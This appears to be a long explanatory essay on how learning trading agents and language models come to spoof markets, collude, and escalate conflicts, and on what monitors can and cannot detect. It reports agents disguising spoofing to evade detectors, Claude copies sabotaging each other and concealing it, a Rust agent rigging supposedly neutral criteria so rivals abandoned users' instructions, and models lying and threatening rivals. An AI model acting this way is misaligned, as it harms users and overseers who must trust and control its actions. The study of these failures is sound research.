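Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most successful candidates from each generation and recombines them with random changes. Each candidate was a list of 800 moves (buy one share, sell one share, or do nothing) to make in a simulated market with 900 other traders, whose trades depended on the asset's underlying value, recent price trends and chance. After 1,500 generations of 10,000 candidates, the best candidate began by buying heavily. The other traders followed the trend and pushed the price higher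 without much help, and the candidate then sold to them at the higher price. Unlike spoofing, which relies on orders that never trade, this pump-and-dump used real trades.

When Mizuta replayed fixed prices that the program's trades could not move, the program bought because the price was below the underlying value. Firms usually test trading programs this way, on historical prices. Such testing keeps a program from discovering manipulation, but a program that keeps learning in a live market could still discover it. Mizuta ran the learning process only once, and the winning list suited a market that repeated the same random events every time, so the experiment shows that manipulation can emerge but not how often.

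Cartea and colleagues asked whether manipulation is the best strategy regardless of how the program learns. Their market maker bases its actions on its own inventory and the imbalance between buy and sell orders in the order book. In each period it can place a small or large limit order on either side, send a market order, or do nothing. Its reward is its change in wealth minus αq², where q is the number of units it holds and α sets the size of the penalty for holding them.

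They proved that manipulation is optimal for some values of α if a large order reliably shifts the book's balance of buy and sell orders and two other conditions hold. Sell orders must trade more often than buy orders when the book is buy-heavy, and less often when it is sell-heavy. Every Nasdaq stock they examined met both of these conditions. Better learning would not stop such a program from manipulating, since a perfect learner would also manipulate.

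The proof assumes that other traders keep reacting to the tilt however often it fools them. García Arenas (2025), who extends the model in the thesis *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, acknowledges that the probabilities may change as other traders adapt. The model also lets at most one unit of the large order trade. A real manipulator could end up with all 1,400 shares, so the model probably understates the spoofer's risk.

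In the model, manipulation stops being profitable as the spread shrinks to zero, because a trader can then use market orders at almost no cost. Gu and colleagues (2024) varied liquidity in a simulation by adding a market maker that always offered to buy and sell, and found that spoofing was much less profitable and less harmful in liquid markets.

Volatility can also protect a market from manipulation. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) studies a trader who must start and end with no shares and has 21 periods to make money. A trade of v shares moves the price permanently in proportion to v^0.1, so ten purchases of one share raise the price by ten units, while one sale of ten shares lowers it by only 1.26. The trader can therefore profit by buying in small pieces and selling in large ones, as long as the extra cost of large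 trades is less than the gain.

The researchers compared a learning agent that knew nothing about this rule with a conventional method that knew the rule's form and estimated its parameters from the same amount of data. At moderate volatility, the learning agent found profitable manipulation and outperformed the conventional method. At low volatility the conventional method did better, and at high volatility neither could find a way to profit from manipulation. An exponent of 0.1 is extreme, but *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) also reports manipulation under the milder square-root rule, by a neural network that was not programmed to manipulate and traded among retail investors who followed one another.

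An inspector who looks for suspicious trading profits can miss some manipulators. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) studied trading agents that also stood to gain from a benchmark, a published figure calculated from market prices. The agents that manipulated the benchmark earned less from trading, but their gains from the benchmark more than made up for it.

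### Traders that coordinate without talking

Learning traders can also coordinate with one another. When Cartea and colleagues let two market makers learn while trading Amazon shares, the programs learned to exploit each other's false signals. In one test, both started with four units to sell and made a decision every half second. Over 50 periods, one averaged 15.2 manipulative sequences and the other 1.2. Cartea and colleagues interpret this as one program leaving the manipulation to the other, so that their large orders do not cancel out. When the two had trained beforehand instead, the averages were 18.3 and 16.2.

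Traders can coordinate without false signals too. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) puts Q-learning programs into a repeated version of a standard model by the economist Albert Kyle. In the model, several informed traders know something about an asset's value, others trade for unrelated reasons, and the price responds to the total of all orders. An informed trader who buys heavily raises the price for itself and the other informed traders. They would all earn more if each traded less, but each has an incentive to trade more.

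The programs learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have under competition. Dou and colleagues identify two mechanisms. When there is little unrelated trading and many investors pay no attention to information, the programs use price triggers. An unexpectedly large price move suggests that somebody has traded too much, and the others respond by trading heavily themselves. Heavy unrelated trading would make that signal harder to detect. In other conditions, the programs permanently abandon aggressive trading after bad results that were partly due to luck. This second mechanism closely resembles the poor exploration that critics suspect in pricing experiments. Under both mechanisms, prices reveal less of what the informed traders know, which harms anyone who relies on those prices.

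Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, whereas Dou and colleagues say their study involved no agreement, communication or intent. Brown's definition fits everyday usage and matters in competition law. But Harrington defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward restraint and punish departures from it, which requires no agreement. Under that definition, about half of what Dou and colleagues found is collusion, because price triggers qualify but over-hasty learning does not.

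### Training an agent not to spoof

Byrd tried to prevent spoofing during training without explicitly defining it. The simulated market had 500 traders who bid at random around private valuations, 500 who traded on the gap between price and value, and ten fast traders who predicted prices from the order book. False orders could mislead only the fast traders.

Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand and recorded what every trader did, in sequences of 20 moves. Of 2.6 million sequences, about 85,000 came from the spoofer. A neural network learned to give each sequence a score, Θ, between 0 for honest and 1 for spoofing. It needed only the type of each move (placing or cancelling an order) and the order's direction (buy or sell). On about 520,000 sequences held back for testing, it wrongly flagged 36 honest ones and missed one case of spoofing. Using order size alone would have missed 92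 percent of the spoofing, although people usually picture spoof orders as conspicuously large.

Next came Q-learning agents that sought only profit. One could buy and sell at once but could not leave orders waiting or cancel them, and it earned a modest honest profit. Another had the full set of moves and discovered spoofing without any encouragement. Byrd then added the recogniser to training in two different ways. The first reduces the reward for closing a profitable position:

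r′ = r × (1 − Θ)

A profit of $1,000 with a score of 0.9 counts as $100 in training. The second method changes how the agent picks its next move. For each candidate move a, the recogniser scores the recent history with that move added, and the agent chooses with probability proportional to

e^(Q(a) × (1 − Θ(a)))

where Q(a) is the estimated value of the move. If two moves both have a value of 2 and their scores are 0 and 0.9, the agent picks the suspicious one 14 percent of the time instead of half. The formula misfires when values are negative, because shrinking a negative number towards zero makes the suspicious move more attractive.

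| Agent | Average score | Agent's profit per day | Average result per order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot leave or cancel orders | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Full set of moves, no guidance | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Reduced reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Changed choice of moves | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

The last column leaves out the fastest of the ten order-book traders, which Byrd reports separately. Guidance reduced the agent's profit from spoofing by about two thirds. It also eliminated the unguided agent's rare but very large losses, which probably occurred when its false orders traded by accident. Together, the ten order-book traders lost about $7 million a day to unguided spoofing. The spoofer kept less than 1 percent of that and most of the rest went to the thousand other traders, so a fine based on the spoofer's profit would be far too small to reflect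 the damage.

The guided agents still earned about 50 times as much as the agent that could not cancel orders, and the order-book traders lost nearly 50 times as much to them. Patient buying with limit orders, which the restricted agent could not do, may explain some of this. The guided agents may also have been misleading the same traders in ways that the recogniser did not detect. Byrd counts behaviour as spoofing when the recogniser gives it a high score, so the results fit both explanations.

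Both methods reduce the reward for suspicious behaviour, whereas constrained training would limit the behaviour itself. With spoofing worth $61,764 a day and honest trading $405, the score would have to exceed 0.99 before honest trading earned the higher reward. If the recogniser wrongly flags an honest pattern, the agent learns to avoid a lawful way of trading. If it misses a form of spoofing, that form keeps its full reward while the alternatives lose theirs, so training pushes the agent towards the undetected form. The low error rate in testing is weak evidence that the recogniser would avoid these errors, because the test cases came from the same hand-written spoofer, which was not designed to evade detection.

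Byrd describes work by Wang and Wellman, who trained a spoofing program and a detector against each other. The spoofer learned to disguise its orders as market making. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) also cites this result as a warning to regulators. Byrd acknowledges that guidance can stop only what the recogniser detects, and suggests using several recognisers together.

### What counts as intent?

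In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made spoofing illegal in commodities and futures markets. Spoofing under the Act means making a bid or offer with the intent to cancel it before it trades. Byrd notes 16 enforcement cases in 2020, one of which ended in a $920 million settlement. For shares, authorities rely on the general ban on manipulation in section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. García Arenas points out that this section concerns manipulation through actual trades, and that courts have extended it to spoofing without making clear what it prohibits.

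The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation puts more weight on effects. Article 12(2)(c) covers placing, changing or cancelling orders, including by algorithm, where this gives or is likely to give false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. Purpose still matters in practice. *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2024) quotes a description by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, of orders on one side of the order book with the intention of trading on the other. EU rules also require firms to test their algorithms for disorderly behaviour before using them.

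The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which enforces the Dodd-Frank ban on spoofing, has said in guidance that reckless trading is not spoofing. Byrd concludes that an agent that learned to spoof by accident may not break the rule. Mizuta cites legal scholar Gregory Scopino's similar argument that the person who built such a program may escape responsibility. A firm that saw the behaviour in testing and deployed the program anyway would have a much weaker excuse.

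An examiner can apply the test by looking for intent in the strategy itself, checking whether a learned policy would cancel an order in every case or only if the market moves. This check would not be enough in the model of Cartea and colleagues, where all unfilled orders, honest or not, lapse after one period. García Arenas adds that a trader could give a false order a short expiry time instead of cancelling it, which the wording of Dodd-Frank might not cover.

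García Arenas proposes looking at what the policy prefers. Take a trader who holds shares and places a large buy order, and calculate its expected future reward in two cases:

V(filled) = expected discounted reward if the buy order trades

V(unfilled) = expected discounted reward if it does not

If the trader then tries to sell and V(unfilled) is greater than V(filled), García Arenas calls the sequence spoofing, because an honest buyer would normally want the order to be filled. The test requires only access to the policy and a good model of the market, not an admission of intent or a theory of machine minds.

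García Arenas's method also reveals manipulation that the Dodd-Frank definition misses. In the Amazon data, traders who minded inventory risk less sometimes preferred the false order to trade, because they could then quickly resell the shares in the book they had just tilted. The order misleads others just as much, but the trader doesn't want to cancel it. Judging traders by preference alone would also catch some innocent ones, such as a market maker who must quote on both sides and hopes one quote won't trade, so García Arenas combines preference with the sequence of orders.

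## How do rivals escalate when each response is reasonable?

A spoofer has to mislead other traders. Rivals can escalate without misleading anybody, because each side's move becomes the reason for the other's next one. In the simplest model of this, each of two sides sets its level (a price, a military budget, a degree of force) as a fixed multiple of the other's last level. If side 1 uses the multiple m₁ and side 2 uses m₂, one round works as follows:

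side 2's new level = m₂ × side 1's old level

side 1's new level = m₁ × side 2's new level = m₁m₂ × side 1's old level

After n rounds, side 1's level is (m₁m₂)ⁿ times its starting level. It grows without limit if the product m₁m₂ is above 1 and shrinks if the product is below 1, so escalation depends on both sides' multiples. If one side always answers with 20 percent more and its rival answers with 30 percent less, the product is 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 and both levels fall. If the rival answers with only 10 percent less, the product is 1.08 and both levels rise.

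### The $23 million book

In 2011, a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's lab went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers also offered new copies, one for $1,730,045.91 and the other for $2,198,177.95 (Nanopolitan, *Internet Meme of the Day*, 2011). The second price is 1.270589 times the first.

The explanation emerged over the following days (Eisen, 2011, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*). Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

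Both rules make sense. Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. Eisen's guess about bordeebook, which had far more customer ratings, is that it did not own the book and would have had to buy a copy elsewhere to fill an order, so it needed a markup. Against a competitor with a fixed price of $100, profnath would charge $99.83 and bordeebook $127.06, and neither price would move again. Against each other, the rules gave

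0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

so both prices rose by about 27 percent a day. Soon after the discovery, bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds give a figure within $50 of the peak that Eisen recorded on April 18. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook followed with $134.97, which is again 1.2706 times as much. From there, the same two rules would need only 51 days to return to the peak.

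Almost any markup would have caused a spiral. Because profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, bordeebook could avoid a spiral only by keeping its own multiple below 1/0.9983, a markup of less than 0.2 percent. A test against a competitor that doesn't react would have missed the problem, just as a trading program had nothing to manipulate in Mizuta's replay of fixed prices.

The high prices for the book about flies were not collusion, since neither seller was threatening the other and few people would pay millions for it. Either seller could have ended the spiral at a profit by returning to a sensible price, but countries in an arms race usually can't stop so easily.

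### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Richardson, who studied the causes of the two world wars, described an arms race with a pair of equations. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, give them as

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of armament. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's weapons, a and b measure how strongly the expense of its own weapons restrains it, and g and h measure its standing hostility.

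If y stayed fixed, the first country would settle at x = (k/a)y + g/a. So k/a corresponds to a bookseller's multiple, and l/b does the same for the second country. The race settles down if the product of the two is below 1, which means

ab > kl

and the first country then ends up at

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

A race that settles can still be expensive. If a and b are 1 and g and h are 10, each country ends up at 20 when k and l are both 0.5, and at 100 when both are 0.9. When both are 1 or above, the race never settles.

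Faria and Martynyuk study what happens when countries act on old information. If every reaction comes after a delay τ, the balance is stable only when

τ < π [(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4D)] / 4D, where D = ab − kl

With a = b = 1 and k = l = 0.5, the limit on the delay is about 1.05, or roughly a year if the coefficients are annual rates. Beyond it, the countries overshoot and correct in growing swings. An earlier analysis put the limit three times too high. Faria and Martynyuk conclude that slow decisions can destroy a peace that both sides want. But in their equations, each country also reacts late to its own level of armament. If countries reacted late only to their rival's armament, ab > kl would be enough for stability whatever the delay. A pause before responding to a rival is therefore not dangerous in itself, provided each side can still adjust its own armament promptly.

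### Language models in simulated crises

The countries in Richardson's model react mechanically, but real rivals may notice that the other side is holding back and take advantage of it. Researchers have used language models to study crises in which the players can reason about each other.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an influential early experiment. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) summarises and partly repeats it. In the original, eight simulated nations, all run by the same model, chose among 27 actions on each of 14 days, from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. The worst was GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human feedback. These models are now several generations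 old.

In their own version, Elbaum and Panter used a small Mistral model and told each nation to write privately about de-escalation before acting. This cut the average escalation score by 57 percent, although some escalation still occurred over the 14 days. Every nation received the same instruction, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when one nation holds back alone.

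In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns, against one another and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. After each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had acted more aggressively, and a large enough lead won the game.

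Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. When one side took a nuclear step, even just a signal, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which varied in size.

GPT-5.2 usually held back in games without a deadline, and it lost all four it played against the other models. Its opponents came to predict that it would not respond forcefully, so they pressed on. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, though one slowly lost territory. In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six of eight, several of them by escalating sharply near the end against opponents that had predicted restraint.

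The rules of the game explain part of this. The more aggressive side gained territory, so each player had a reason to exceed the aggression it expected from the other, and thus to keep its multiple above 1. A player could also win with a nuclear strike, and the death toll did not count against it. Between 5 and 15 percent of nuclear-level actions turned by accident into more aggressive ones, never into milder ones. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a lower step it had chosen. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are few, and that the effect of the deadlines is hard to isolate because they belonged to particular scenarios. The games are better evidence of what these models do when aggression is rewarded than of what they would do in a real crisis.

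*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions and found much less nuclear use. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers to scenarios written by experts in international relations, with real countries making the decisions. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers. With threats included, the share ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

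The contrast with Payne's 95 percent is smaller than it looks, because Payne counts games while Jensen and colleagues count individual answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or about 31 decisions per game. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include it. The remaining difference must come from the exchange between the players, the rules or the choice of models.

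Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, used a third design, in which nine models each made one decision after nine fixed rounds of a board game. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate, and was told that the country's leaders expected to win. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 percent of runs in every condition, even when its side was certain to win anyway. The same model chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study, and crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 percent of its open-ended games in Payne's.

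So a model has no single multiple that a tester could measure once and write into a rule. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was certain to win without a strike, it still launched one in 40 percent of Touchent's English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts.

### Three agents on one machine

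The conflicts in the crisis games are imaginary, but Anthropic also put agents into a small real one, described in the same August 2026 publication as its pricing experiment. The researchers had three copies of a Claude model translate the same program on a shared machine, each into a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. Each run lasted four hours, and the researchers did 120 runs per model.

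Nobody had told the agents to compete, and each task was ordinary. But one agent's progress undid another's, and all the models soon treated this as deliberate obstruction. They began to protect their own work and sabotage the others'. The sabotage grew more aggressive as the agents responded to one another, and some disguised what they were doing. This resembles the bookseller spiral, except that the agents changed their methods as well as the strength of their response.

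Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended: one agent shut the others out by force, all but one gave up, all three accepted a truce, or the conflict was still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, one of the newest models tested, 98 percent ended in a truce. In many of the successful runs, agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They apologised in messages, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in.

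Greater ability did not reliably make the conflict gentler. The Mythos models often locked the others out first and made peace afterwards, so counting only final outcomes misses some of the damage done along the way. Several groups of Mythos 5 agents also agreed to test which language performed best and let the winner keep the program. The agent working in Rust, a fast language, looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. The conflict ended peacefully, but the users might have preferred to decide for themselves.

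In every run, all three agents were copies of one model, so the 98 percent figure doesn't measure how a Mythos 5 agent would fare against one that keeps fighting. GPT-5.2's restraint failed in that situation in Payne's games.

### A cap on each step

The simplest prohibition limits how far an agent may raise its level in one move. Suppose Amazon had capped price increases at 5 percent a day. Bordeebook would have raised its price by 5 percent each day instead of 27, and profnath would have followed. Starting at $134.97, the price would have taken about 248 days to reach its peak instead of 51. The cap gives people more time to notice the spiral but doesn't stop it, because the product of the two sellers' multiples is still above 1.

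A cap does more against sudden moves than gradual ones. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 went from a conventional operation to a broad nuclear campaign in a single turn, and an accident then turned that into all-out war. A rule against skipping steps would have prevented the jump, but not Claude's steadier climb to nuclear threats in other games. The cap should apply only to increases, so that a side can still back down at once.

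An absolute ceiling would stop any spiral. For the price of a book, any limit of a few hundred dollars would have worked. In a crisis, a ceiling might prevent a response that a side needs, and somebody still has to decide where to set it.

### A limit on the response

A designer can instead limit the multiple itself. If both sides may answer with up to 10 percent more than they received, the product can reach 1.21, so even a limit that sounds moderate permits a spiral. Each side must answer with less than it received to rule out a spiral between any pair of rivals. If both multiples are 0.9, the effect of an accident shrinks by 19 percent a round and halves in a little over three rounds, even if the rival mistakes the accident for an attack.

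Such a limit requires a common scale for comparing moves. Prices have one, but when one agent has just shut another out of a machine, it is much harder to say what a slightly weaker response would be. The limit must also apply only to moves that increase the harm, since a limit on matching price cuts would keep prices high.

One side can sometimes calm a race by itself. In the Richardson example, both countries react with a coefficient of 0.9 and end up at 100. If only one lowers its coefficient to 0.5, they settle at about 27 and 35. Both spend far less, although the restrained country is now the weaker one. But this works only because its rival follows a fixed rule and cuts back as the threat recedes. GPT-5.2's opponents pushed harder when they saw restraint. A more reactive rival also requires more restraint. If the rival's coefficient is 2, a country must keep its own below 0.5 for spending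 to settle.

Training an agent to stand up for itself also has drawbacks. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) reports that Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business contest after Anthropic trained it to resist hostile agents. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to the combination of that training and other business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared in a later model trained without either. Anderson sees a general tension between preventing others from exploiting an agent and keeping that agent out of needless conflict.

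### A joint limit and its verification

A joint limit binds both sides, either by capping the sum of their levels or by keeping the product of their multiples below 1, so neither has to accept a disadvantage alone. It requires someone who can observe both sides. Amazon could have done this for the booksellers, and even Eisen, an outsider, worked out both multiples from public prices. If the parties are competing AI companies, competition law may restrict what they can agree to.

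Each side also needs a reason to comply. The inequality for the grim trigger can be extended to include slow detection. M, D and N are now the payoffs per period under compliance, during an undetected breach and after the agreement collapses. If a breach goes unnoticed for T periods, complying is at least as good as breaching when

δᵀ ≥ (D − M) / (D − N)

For the two fishing crews, the right-hand side is 1/2. At a discount factor of 0.95, cheating is profitable unless they discover overfishing within 13 periods. Inspectors therefore have to be fast as well as accurate, and able to tell accidents from breaches. Payne's players could not tell them apart, because only the side that had the accident knew about it.

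Checking past behaviour isn't enough for learning agents or language models. GPT-5.2's early restraint was genuine but a poor guide to what it would do at a deadline. An inspector would have to know how the deployed model would respond in situations that haven't arisen yet, and whether its owner has since changed the model or its instructions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation, so arms control agreements on such models would be unenforceable today.

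Detecting a breach immediately doesn't help if the breach itself decides the contest, because there is no later round in which to punish it. A joint limit then has to restrict the means of breaching it as well as the conduct. On Anthropic's shared machine, for example, the limit could have denied every agent the power to lock out the others.

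## Why can a rule about single actions not forbid the pattern?

Denying agents the power to lock one another out of a machine works as a rule about a single action because a lockout does harm whatever came before it. But most moves in collusion, spoofing and escalation, such as setting a price of 1.925, cancelling a bid or increasing a military budget, may be innocent or not depending on the moves around them and on how the agent would have reacted to something else. An inspector who wants to forbid the pattern therefore has to examine more than one move, and needs more information as the examination broadens.

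### Four things an inspector can examine

| Object of the rule | Example of a rule | What the inspector needs |
|---|---|---|
| One action | No price above 1.70 | The move itself |
| One agent's history | No sale within a second of cancelling a large bid | All of one agent's moves, in order |
| The joint history | No reply stronger than 0.9 times the move it answers | Every agent's moves, in order |
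| The strategy | No lower price because a rival once cut its own | The agent's moves in situations that never arose |

A rule that covers one agent's history can address spoofing, because the same trader places the false bid, cancels it and sells. But it cannot distinguish a spoofer from a fund that changed its mind, which is why García Arenas looks at what the trading policy prefers. For escalation, the rule must cover both agents' history, because the multiple that one bookseller applies to the other's price cannot be worked out without the other's prices. Even the joint history is not enough when a model holds back until a deadline, as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's games. Collusion, as Harrington defines it, is a property of the agents' strategy.

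One agent's history can look honest even when the joint history does not. In an auction where the highest bid wins and the seller receives it, two bidders might each bid an amount that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If they bid independently, the seller receives 2/3 on average. If they always bid the same amount as each other, the seller receives only 1/2 on average, yet each bidder's own record looks the same in both cases. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a test of single bidders can't distinguish coordinated bidders from honest ones. If it wrongly flags 5 percent of honest bidders, it also flags 5 percent of coordinated ones, however long the record. The proof requires the bidders' shared signal to be fresh in each round. In the paper's simulations, a test that compared the two bidders detected the coordination reliably.

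A ban on correlated bids would catch innocent bidders. Xu and colleagues ran twenty language models in auctions and found a slight correlation (0.053) between the bids of two copies of the same model with different instructions, and practically none between different models. Two firms could therefore coordinate a little just by buying the same model. In real auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, the bids of ordinary pairs of bidders were already so correlated that, to keep false alarms to 5 percent, a screen would have to ignore any correlation below a threshold of between 0.50 and 0.81.

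A rule on the joint history of actions works better when collusion visibly changes the market. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, studied language models that chose how much of several goods to sell and tended to divide the goods between them. When the researchers attached penalties to public evidence of coordination, the share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50 to 5.6 percent. But real sellers may also specialise because each makes one good more cheaply, and such a rule could penalise them.

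### Two markets with the same record

High prices held up by threats leave no such shape. Consider two markets that both follow the logit formula with the usual values, except for cost. In one, two sellers with a unit cost of 1 use trigger strategies and charge the monopoly price. In the other, two sellers with a unit cost of 1.531 compete honestly. The honest sellers' competitive price satisfies

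p − c = μ / (1 − q), and 1.925 − 1.531 = 0.394 = 0.25 / (1 − 0.365)

so neither would gain by changing its price, even if the market closed tomorrow. Cost does not appear in the demand formula, so equal prices produce equal sales.

| | Colluding sellers | Competing sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.925 each | 1.925 each |
| Share of customers | 36.5% each | 36.5% each |
| Customers who buy nothing | 27.0% | 27.0% |
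| Unit cost | 1.000 | 1.531 |
| Profit | 0.337 each | 0.144 each |
| Price under competition | 1.473 | 1.925 |

A monitor that receives only prices and sales gets the same input from both markets, so it must give the same verdict on both. If it stops the colluders, it also stops the honest sellers. If it decides partly at random, it stops both equally often. A longer record only repeats the same numbers. Nor is there anything special about 1.925, because for any price p and share q the inspector can solve for the cost that would make the record competitive:

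c = p − μ / (1 − q)

Changing conditions make the innocent explanation harder to believe. Suppose the quality of seller 2's product rises from 2 to 2.2. If the sellers compete, seller 1 loses customers and cuts its price to about 1.90. If they maximise joint profit, seller 1 raises its price to about 2.01, because many of the customers it drives away go to seller 2. To explain that increase as competition, an inspector would have to suppose that seller 1's cost rose from 1.53 to 1.69 just as its rival's product improved. *A Price-Regression Test of Collusive Conduct* (2025) relies on such differences. They help an auditor who can make statistical assumptions about unknown costs, but prices and sales alone never rule out the possibility that seller 1's cost happened to rise at the same time.

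### What a monitor can enforce

Computer scientists have a general account of what watching a program can achieve. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considers monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule, as a firewall does. Schneider proves that such a monitor can only enforce a rule that meets three conditions:

- The rule judges each run on its own, without reference to other runs.
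- Once the beginning of a run breaks the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Rules of this kind are called safety properties. For example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. A ban on selling within a second of cancelling a large bid has the same form, and so does a limit on how strongly a rival may respond.

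A monitor must also be able to prevent the forbidden step. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a set number of seconds. A monitor can't enforce this rule because it can stop a program but can't stop time from passing. In an arms race, a monitor that controls only one side can't enforce a cap on the two sides' combined level of arms, because it can't stop the other side from building.

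Collusion by threat fails the first condition. When the price holds steady at 1.925, the threat is what a seller would have done after a price cut, and Schneider's monitors have no information about "alternative possible executions". A more powerful monitor, which can insert or suppress moves, can enforce some additional rules, but it still observes only one run.

A designer can replace a rule that a monitor cannot enforce with a stricter one that it can. The stricter rule may also forbid harmless runs, and at the extreme it forbids the program to do anything at all. Price caps and limits on repricing are substitutes of this kind, so we need to ask how much lawful conduct each one forbids.

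### Comparing runs that never happened

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes the rules that such monitors miss. It represents a system by the set of all traces the system could produce, where a trace is the record of one run. An ordinary rule is a set of permitted traces, and a system complies if all its traces are in that set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, so it specifies which whole systems are acceptable. Whether one trace is permissible can therefore depend on what else the system could have done.

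The main example is secrecy. A user without clearance should see the same output whether or not somebody else has issued secret commands. No single run can show whether a system meets this requirement, because an inspector has to compare a run with the secret commands to one without them.

The rule against punishing price cuts needs the same kind of comparison. Imagine two possible runs of the colluding market:

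- Both sellers charge 1.925 in every period up to the 50th, and seller 2 charges 1.925 again in the 51st.
- Everything is the same up to the 49th period, but seller 1 charges 1.66 in the 50th and seller 2 charges 1.473 in the 51st.

Either run could be innocent by itself, but comparing them shows that seller 2 lowered its price because of seller 1's cut. The inspector also compares seller 1's discounted profits from the 50th period on. These are 6.75 without the cut and 4.65 with it, so the reaction deters cuts. Two long but finite runs are enough because distant profits count for little. Clarkson and Schneider call a rule 2-safety if a pair of finite runs can always expose a violation.

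A good rule of this type is still hard to write. A ban on any dependence on a rival's past prices would outlaw ordinary price matching. A designer might instead let sellers react only to the latest prices, following Farrell's distinction between answering a current price and punishing a past one. The Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues would have complied with that rule and still fought price wars over several periods, because each program also reacted to its own low price from the period before.

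Clarkson and Schneider imagine an observer who can reset the system and run it again. Nobody can reset a real market, but anyone with a copy of a pricing program can run two copies side by side and treat them as one larger system. Clarkson and Schneider prove that every 2-safety rule about the program then becomes an ordinary safety property of the pair. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys methods for checking such rules and for building systems that satisfy them.

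The number of comparisons can be a serious obstacle. A Q-learner with 225 possible histories is easy to check, but an agent that reads the last 100 periods of two sellers' prices, on a grid of 15 prices, has 15²⁰⁰ possible histories, a number with 236 digits. An inspector can only sample these, for example by testing how the agent responds to a price cut. If the agent also chooses partly at random, one pair of runs proves little, and the inspector has to compare how often the agent makes each choice over many runs.

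### Costs, patience and price caps

A monitor that also saw the sellers' costs could tell the two markets in the table apart, provided it knew demand as well. If customers were more attached to their preferred product, with μ = 0.5875 and a = 2.10, two honest sellers with a cost of 1 would also charge 1.925 and serve 36.5 percent of customers each. Costs can also be hard to observe. A shop selling its last ten units gives up the chance to sell them later at a higher price, and no invoice records that cost.

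Even a regulator who knew cost and demand perfectly could tell only that a price is high, not why. A rule against high margins would therefore also catch sellers who charge high prices without any threat. A regulator who wants low prices might accept this, but if the aim is to forbid only collusion, the rule would punish lawful decisions.

The monitor could instead wait for somebody to cut a price and watch the response, which would reveal part of the strategy without access to the program. But an effective threat prevents the cuts that would expose it, and customers lose 0.388 per period while the monitor waits.

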